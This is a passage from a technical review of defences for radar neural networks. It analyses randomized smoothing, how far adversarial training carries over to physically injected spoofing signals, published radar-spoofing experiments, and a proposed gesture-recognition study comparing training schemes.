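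Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer under the noise, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.1 and the network classifies 99% of noisy copies as "pedestrian", R is 0.23, which means that no error can occur within that distance. The linear example gave the same number, but as the distance to an error.

A good result requires a network that classifies noisy inputs well, so noise augmentation is the natural way to train it. More noise gives a larger radius but lowers ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report this trade-off for ImageNet, a large set of photographs with 1,000 classes:

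| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius R | Accuracy guaranteed within R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, which is particularly useful for radar because the "classifier" can be the whole chain from the samples through the Fourier transforms and CFAR to the network. The guarantee does not depend on gradients, so thresholds that block them neither weaken nor inflate it. In contrast, masked gradients can make a network appear more robust to a PGD attack than it is.

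The size of the guarantee is less encouraging. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in the real and imaginary parts of each sample, and the transforms preserve energy. The smoothing noise then has an average power of 2σ² in every cell of the map. The largest false peak within the radius has power R², so its strength relative to the smoothing noise is

R² / (2σ²) = [Φ⁻¹(p_A)]² / 2

For p_A = 99%, the guarantee covers false peaks with up to 2.7 times the power of the added noise, or 4.3 dB above it, so these peaks barely stand out. If the smoothing noise has four times the power of the receiver noise, the guarantee extends to false peaks up to 10.3 dB above the original receiver noise, but the noise floor rises by 7 dB and the signal-to-noise ratio of every real echo falls by the same amount. An ordinary interference burst is far outside the guaranteed radius. The 2 µs burst in the earlier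 example has 19 times the permitted L2 norm in a single chirp.

No classifier can detect weak pedestrian echoes and also be robust to every disturbance of the same strength. If two frames are identical except that one contains a pedestrian's echo with an L2 norm of D, and the network labels both correctly, each frame has a guaranteed radius within which its label cannot change. The two radii cannot add up to more than D, because some input between the frames would then need both labels.

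Computing time is another obstacle. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99%, the network must give the same answer for all of 688 noisy copies. The detector of Brodeski and colleagues takes about 20 ms per frame, so processing 688 copies one after another would take almost 14 seconds, while the car radars simulated by Longman and colleagues produce 25 to 30 frames per second. A developer could still compute the guarantees offline to compare networks.

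No published work appears to apply randomized smoothing to automotive or millimetre-wave radar. The closest is *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which adapts the method to networks that identify how a radio signal is modulated. It criticises ordinary smoothing for ignoring the characteristics of the signals. Radar tasks such as gesture or activity recognition would be the easiest place to start, since their networks are small and a decision every second or so is often enough.

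## Whether robustness to digital attacks carries over to injected signals

Most robust accuracies reported for radar networks are measured against an attacker who edits stored or processed data. A roadside attacker can only send or reflect a signal. Training against edits helps against this attacker if the signal changes the network's input in ways the training covered, or if the network has learned robustness that extends to other changes.

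Let s be the samples that the radar would record without an attack, u what the injected signal adds to them, and R all the processing before the network. The network's input then changes by

δ = R(s + u) − R(s)

A network that is truly robust within the budget ε will resist the injected signal if no value in δ exceeds ε. If any value does, the training gives no guarantee, and only an experiment can show whether the network still resists the signal.

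### What a sender can and cannot set

A sender controls a few physical properties of the injected signal. Its delay sets a false target's apparent distance, its phase change from chirp to chirp sets the apparent velocity, and its power sets the height of the peak. Its timing determines which frames it affects. The target's apparent direction depends mainly on the sender's position.

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, tested false echoes on a 60 GHz car radar. Their equipment produced reliable false targets only when it was within 26 m of the radar and within about 10 degrees of its line of sight. They also combined two senders to make a single false target appear at an angle between the two.

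A sender cannot choose the value of each cell. A steady signal produces a peak whose shape depends on the radar's window function, and the peak's phase is very hard to control because a 77 GHz carrier completes a cycle in 13 picoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond moves a false target by 15 cm, which is one range cell at a bandwidth of 1 GHz, but it shifts the phase by 77 full cycles. A sender can therefore hit the right cell without knowing whether the signal will strengthen or weaken an echo already there.

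This makes it hard to weaken several echoes at once. An injected signal with half the amplitude of an echo reduces the echo by 6 dB if their phases are exactly opposite. With a random phase, it reduces the echo by 3 dB or more in only 23% of cases. For 20 target cells with independent phases, the chance that all 20 fall by at least 3 dB is less than one in a trillion. PGD applied to a finished power map can lower all 20 every time.

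The antennas also restrict injected signals, because a signal's direction fixes its phase differences between the receivers. In a radar with 12 channels, a single sender can therefore cause changes in only a twelfth of the dimensions, apart from reflections off other objects, whereas PGD on the stored data can alter all 12 channels independently.

### A false target lies outside the usual budget

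When a range-Doppler map spanning 60 dB is scaled to values from 0 to 1, a per-cell budget of 0.1 allows each cell to change by up to 6 dB.

| Injected signal | Change on the map | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|
| False target 6 dB above the noise | 0.10 | A few |
| False target 20 dB above the noise | 0.33 | A few |
| False target 40 dB above the noise | 0.67 | A few |
| Interference that raises the noise floor by 15 dB | 0.25 | Nearly all background cells |
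| Signal 20 dB weaker than an echo in the same cell | At most 0.015 | The echo's cell |

A false target 20 dB above the noise is more than three times the budget, although an attacker needs little power to create one because of the gain from the Fourier transforms. A false target within the budget would be too weak to pass a CFAR threshold of 10 dB, so training with this budget includes no false target that an ordinary radar would detect.

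The injected target is a problem because its change to the input is concentrated in a few cells, even though the total size of the change is modest. If tapering spreads the 20 dB target over nine cells, the change has an L2 size of at most 1.0, whereas PGD may change all 32,768 cells by 0.1, for an L2 size of 18. A network can learn to ignore many small differences between cells and still respond strongly to a single difference of 0.33.

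Raising the budget to 0.33 would cover the false target but make the training unworkable, because the original labels would no longer be correct. Every cell could change by 20 dB, so the attack could erase any real target up to 20 dB above the noise and create an equally strong one anywhere else.

The last row of the table is more favourable. An injected signal that slightly alters a strong echo stays well within the budget, so adversarial training may help against attempts to change how a network classifies a large object. However, the rest of the signal must also stay within the budget, and the same injected signal can be large compared with the background.

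### Camera networks and physical patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) directly tested a similar mismatch for camera images in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They trained networks against small changes to every pixel, then attacked them with large changes to a small part of the image. The large changes imitated patterned eyeglass frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. They simulated both on digital images, so the attacker did not have to deal with printing or changing viewpoints.

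The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of each image. The most robust network was trained with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its clean accuracy was below 70%, about 20 percentage points lower than the original network, and strong attacks still reduced its accuracy to under 40%. On stop signs, most versions of adversarial training did at best slightly better than ordinary training, and the best version stayed below 50% under strong attacks. This test used only 40 signs, so small differences between the versions mean little.

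With randomized smoothing, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak eyeglass attacks but stayed slightly above 60% under strong sticker attacks.

Wu and colleagues found that these networks were much more robust to the small changes they had trained on, which suggests a mismatch between the training and the test rather than a failure to train. Raising the limit on the size of those changes did not solve the problem. Training on faces made no progress at a limit of 16, and training on stop signs at a limit of 32 produced errors on more than 90% of clean images. Training against a rectangle with arbitrary contents, placed wherever it did the most damage, gave high robustness to the physical attacks they studied.

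A false radar target resembles a patch because both make a large change in a small area. This similarity is good evidence that a per-cell limit is the wrong model for false targets, but it doesn't show how badly a radar network would fail. The network might cope better with a false target, because the sender sets only a few quantities, while the designer of a patch can choose every pixel. It might also do worse, because a false echo may be identical to the echo of a real car, whereas a stop sign with stickers on it still differs from other signs. Interference that raises the noise across the map has no counterpart in these patch experiments.

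Mismatched training sometimes works. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on malware detectors in which training against norm-bounded attacks protected against attacks that an adversary could carry out. In the closest comparison for radar, Goodwin and colleagues tested the reverse case. They trained on changes to the signal and tested on changes to the finished image, and the gain was barely distinguishable from chance.

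### What physical experiments have measured

In field tests, Sun and colleagues (2020) made false obstacles appear 13, 27 and 40 m ahead of a test car, which they drove at about 10 mph in an empty car park. They fed the radar's detections to Baidu's Apollo driving software. In simulated traffic, the software kept the car stopped at a green light, braked hard, or changed lanes. The researchers also shifted the apparent position of a real obstacle to 6 degrees off the car's path, about 4 m to the side at a distance of 40 m.

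The effect on the radar data was real, but the driving decisions took place in software, so no car braked for a false obstacle at 50 km/h. The radar estimated directions with a conventional algorithm, and the study did not test an adversarially trained network.

In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) attacked a 77 GHz radar over the air without synchronising their transmitter to it. Several false objects appeared at different angles and moved towards the radar. The paper gives their speed as both 0.016 m/s and 0.5 km/h, which differ by a factor of almost nine, though both are slower than walking pace.

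The same signals raised the noise level, which alone did not hide strong reflectors. When strong false objects were also present, CFAR rejected the real objects and kept only the false ones. Ordean and Garcia used CFAR to decide what counted as an object, so their results apply to the stage before a point-cloud network. A network that receives only the points CFAR keeps cannot recover the rejected ones from that frame, however it was trained.

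Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) showed in *MadRadar* that an attacker does not need to know the radar's settings in advance. Their system estimates the settings while the radar is running, then adds, removes or moves detections in the radar's point cloud. Keeping the settings secret is therefore weak protection if they stay the same.

Optimised signals are a more demanding test than simple false targets. In simulations by Dorje and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge used gradients to choose signals that replaced one object in a close-range image with another. Without a power limit, the attack needed an average of 0.38 times the sensing power against classical algorithms and 1.5 times against learned ones. When attack power was limited to a tenth of the sensing power, most learned algorithms produced images closer to the true scene than to the attacker's chosen image. But ViT's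 images had a structural similarity of 0.60 to the attacker's image and 0.35 to the true one, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The learned algorithms had received no adversarial training, so it cannot explain their average advantage. The comparison is also uneven, because three of the five could process only simulated data. Dorje and colleagues did not transmit their optimised signals live because affordable hardware cannot synchronise precisely enough. They suggest a defence similar to adversarial training as future work.

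Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, tested a neural network with physical signals, but with 5 GHz Wi-Fi rather than radar. They used a metasurface, a panel whose reflections a computer can control, to alter the signals in a room so that a receiver recorded a movement nobody was making. They had trained the network to classify five activities, using only genuine recordings.

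| Study | Effect on the data | How the signal reached the data | What interpreted the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | False obstacles, shifted angles | Live transmission | Conventional processing and driving software |
| Ordean and Garcia | False moving objects, hidden real ones | Live transmission | CFAR |
| Hunt and colleagues | Added, removed and moved detections | Live transmission | Radar point-cloud processing |
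| Dorje and colleagues | Hidden or replaced objects | Simulation from measured waveforms | Five classical and five learned imaging algorithms |
| Kortz and colleagues | Movements that did not happen | Live reflection | Activity classifier with ordinary training |

None of these studies reports how an adversarially trained network responds to an injected signal. The comparison of possible changes and the camera results give strong reason to doubt that robust accuracy under PGD applies to false targets, but neither is a measurement on radar.

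### Randomised chirps can bring a false target within the budget

Changing the radar's own signal can reduce the mismatch. Sun and colleagues (2020) gave each chirp a random starting phase. The radar can correct for these phases, so a real echo still forms a peak, while a signal from a sender who doesn't know them produces a smear.

For a frame of 128 chirps, the smear spreads a false target's energy over 128 velocity cells. A target that would have been 20 dB above the noise has a power of 100, relative to a noise power of 1, and spreading reduces this to about 0.8 per cell. The average level in that row of the map rises by only 2.5 dB, or 0.04 on the scaled map, instead of by 0.33 in one place. This average change is below the budget of 0.1, although individual cells will vary more. Adversarial training and noise augmentation are both better suited to this weak, noise-like disturbance than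 to a large change in one place.

The protection works only if the sender cannot learn each chirp's phase in time. Ordean and Garcia expect phase randomisation to do little against their attack unless the radar also filters the signal, and they prefer random starting frequencies. The attacks tested in the two papers differ, so a developer would have to try the defence against both.

Sun and colleagues (2020) also trained a detector on 3,000 signals recorded without an attack, using simple statistics of each signal's amplitude and phase. It flagged 98.9% of 3,000 spoofed signals. The test set contained only spoofed signals, so this result doesn't measure false alarms. Their radar sends about 237 frames per second, so even with one check per frame, a 1% false alarm rate would cause more than two false alarms a second.

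### Some false echoes have no learnable answer

Training a network to reject false objects requires some difference between them and real ones. If an injected signal makes the radar record exactly what it would record from a real car, then

R(s + u) = R(s′)

where s′ contains the real car. Every network f then gives the same output for both, so training cannot separate them, just as it cannot separate a sharp false target caused by mutual interference from a real one. Kortz and colleagues make this point about sensing in general, noting that a faithful imitation deceives even an ideal classifier.

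An injected target must be consistent across several measurements. A false car that comes 1 m closer every 50 ms should have a radial velocity of 20 m/s, and a network that reads several frames could detect a mismatch. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) imitated distance and velocity together, keeping the false measurements consistent with the physics of vehicle motion. Checks on velocity or against other sensors can complement training, but a check fails if the attacker makes the false signal consistent with what it tests.

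For a car, the right response to a convincing false echo may well be to brake. Ordean and Garcia note that safety systems tend to act when any one sensor indicates a danger, since ignoring a real obstacle can be worse than stopping for a false one. A network that learned to dismiss ordinary echoes would be more robust to injected signals, but it would also be more dangerous on the road because it could ignore real obstacles.

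Real imitations are often imperfect, and training can make use of their flaws. The Wi-Fi classifier of Kortz and colleagues was 92.0% accurate on genuine recordings. It assigned 58.0% of the imitations to the activity the attackers intended when they had an extra antenna in the room, and 34.0% when they had practised only in a copy of the room, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers shuffled the imitations in time, these figures fell to 19.3% and 20.7%, so the classifier was responding to the sequence of the motion.

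Errors in the imitations appeared as noise across the spectrogram. The noise masked slow activities such as sitting down and made the classifier favour walking and clapping. Training on noisy recordings could therefore make this attack more successful, because a classifier that tolerates noise would be better at recognising the activity the attacker intended to imitate. Kortz and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat noise tolerance as protection from spoofing. A classifier with a separate "manipulated signal" class, trained on imperfect imitations, might use the same errors to detect an attack.

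Adversarial training has a clearer purpose when the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, an injected signal may add a few velocities to a pedestrian's echo so that the network reports a cyclist. The pedestrian is still visible in the data, so the network should still report a pedestrian.

### Training through a simulated radar

The inner loop of adversarial training can search over signals instead of cell values. The training problem then becomes

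min over θ of the average over (s, y) of [ max over p in P of the average over h of L(f_θ(R(s + u(p, h))), y) ]

Here p contains the quantities that the sender controls, such as delay, velocity and power, and P sets their limits. h contains conditions that the sender cannot control, including timing errors and reflections in the surroundings. The function u(p, h) is the simulated signal as it would appear in the recorded samples. For one recording, the procedure is:

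```
draw a recording s with label y
draw several settings p within the limits P
for each setting:
    draw random conditions h several times
    add each simulated signal u(p, h) to s and run the radar processing R
    average the network's loss over the random conditions
keep the setting with the highest average loss
improve it with a few gradient steps, staying within P
if the label is still valid, update the weights on this setting with new random conditions
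```

Averaging over conditions prevents the attack from relying on precision that no sender has. For example, an injected signal in the same cell as an echo, with a tenth of the echo's amplitude, raises the power there by an average of only 1% over all phases. An attack that depends on the phase therefore has almost no average effect, so the search moves to settings that work under most conditions. Guesmi and Alouani applied this principle by optimising their noise over many delays.

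The procedure starts with random settings because gradients are a poor guide for choosing a false target's distance. If a false target is 30 m from a pedestrian, moving it by 15 cm barely affects how the network classifies the pedestrian, so the gradient does not show that a much larger move would cause an error. A false target has few settings, so a random search can cover them reasonably well. In Tu and colleagues' lidar experiment, random shapes alone produced most of the gain.

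The search still requires a lot of computation. With 20 random settings and eight sets of conditions for each, it takes 160 forward passes per recording before any gradient steps. A program can save some computation by transforming the recording and the simulated signals once and adding them on the complex map, but the network must still process every combination.

The label check can follow the same rules as for simulated interference. It should also exclude cells that contain a convincing false object from the loss, because training on them would teach the network to ignore real objects.

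### What fails if the simulator is wrong

As with simulated interference, a network trained on too narrow a range of power is unprepared for stronger signals, but developers can easily widen that range. They are more likely to overlook a detail of the signal's shape.

An omission in the simulator can lead the network to learn a false clue. If every simulated false target forms a perfectly sharp peak, while real echoes in the recordings are slightly blurred, the network can lower its loss by treating sharpness as a sign of manipulation. Its accuracy in the simulator would be excellent, but it would miss a real transmitter whose clock drift blurs the peak, and it might reject the sharp echo of a metal sign.

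The metasurface experiments by Kortz and colleagues show how large the errors can be. They rebuilt their sensing setup in another room with the same types of device and the same geometry. When they applied the same sequence of random panel settings in both rooms, the correlation between the responses was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for repeated measurements in the original room. Squaring these figures suggests that the copy reproduced about half of the variation, and the repeated measurements about nine tenths. A computer model of a room would have to be very accurate to match even the physical copy.

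These errors hurt an attacker too, as the drop from 58.0% to 34.0% suggests, although the attackers in the copied room also had to record their own versions of the activities. A defender has the advantage of being able to train on many inaccurate models of a room or street, provided that the real one falls within their range, whereas an attacker needs an accurate model of the real one. Varying the simulated reflections, clock drift and equipment is therefore more useful to a defender than refining a single scene.

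Testing on the simulator used for training cannot reveal effects that the simulator omits. Developers could keep some simulated conditions out of training and use them for testing, but they also need to test with live signals. Comparing simulated and recorded signals before training would catch the simplest mistakes in power, timing and peak shape.

### An experiment with four training schemes

Gesture recognition at 77 GHz would be a practical test case because the networks are small, errors endanger nobody, and the true gesture is known. Researchers could transmit the test signals in a shielded room to avoid affecting other radars.

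All networks would use the same architecture, read the same complex range-Doppler maps and train on the same recordings. They would differ only in the disturbance added during training:

| Training scheme | Disturbance during training |
|---|---|
| Standard | None |
| Digital adversarial | PGD on the complex map, with a limit on each cell |
| Random | Noise and simulated interference |
| Simulated injection | The most harmful signal from the radar model |

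The last three schemes need matched power, so researchers would measure the energy of the hand's echo after removing stationary reflections, then limit each disturbance to the same fraction of that energy, such as 1%, 10% or 100%. For the digital scheme, they would choose ε so that changing every cell by ε produces a disturbance with the permitted energy. In a map of 32,768 cells, the change in each cell would then have 1/181 of the amplitude of a single peak with the same energy. Another network, trained with an L2 limit instead of the per-cell limit, would show how much of any failure comes from the choice of norm.

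Researchers would test each network on clean recordings, PGD attacks on the map, and live injected signals at the same three energy levels. Half of the live signals would have random settings, and the other half would have settings optimised against that network in the simulator before transmission. If optimised signals did no more damage than random ones of equal power, either ordinary interference would be causing the damage or the simulator would be too inaccurate to guide the attack.

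Testing every network against live attacks would be slow. Because signals normally add linearly at the receiver, researchers can instead record each injected signal in the empty room and add its samples to recordings of gestures made without an attack. They could then use a smaller set of recordings with both the gesture and the attack present to check for effects that adding samples misses, such as a saturated receiver or a body blocking the injected signal.

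The test recordings should come from people and at least one room not included in the training data. Eight people making six gestures eight times each would provide 384 recordings. If the recordings are independent, that is about enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy at the 5% significance level. One person's gestures resemble each other, so adding people would be better than adding repetitions. Training each scheme from five random starts would show how much the results vary by chance and require 20 networks for each energy level.

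The main result would be the share of the achievable protection that digital training provides:

transfer = (A_digital − A_standard) / (A_injection − A_standard)

Each A is the accuracy of one training scheme under live injected signals. If accuracy were 30% with standard training, 36% with digital adversarial training and 60% with simulated injection, the transfer would be (36 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 20%. The ratio is meaningful only if simulated injection clearly outperforms standard training. If it outperformed standard training in the simulator but not with live signals, the problem would be in the simulator's model of the radar.

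Researchers should test faithful imitations separately by reproducing, in an empty room, the signal of a genuine gesture. Networks trained under all four schemes would probably accept a faithful imitation, but comparing them would still show whether those trained on noise accept poor imitations more often than the others do.
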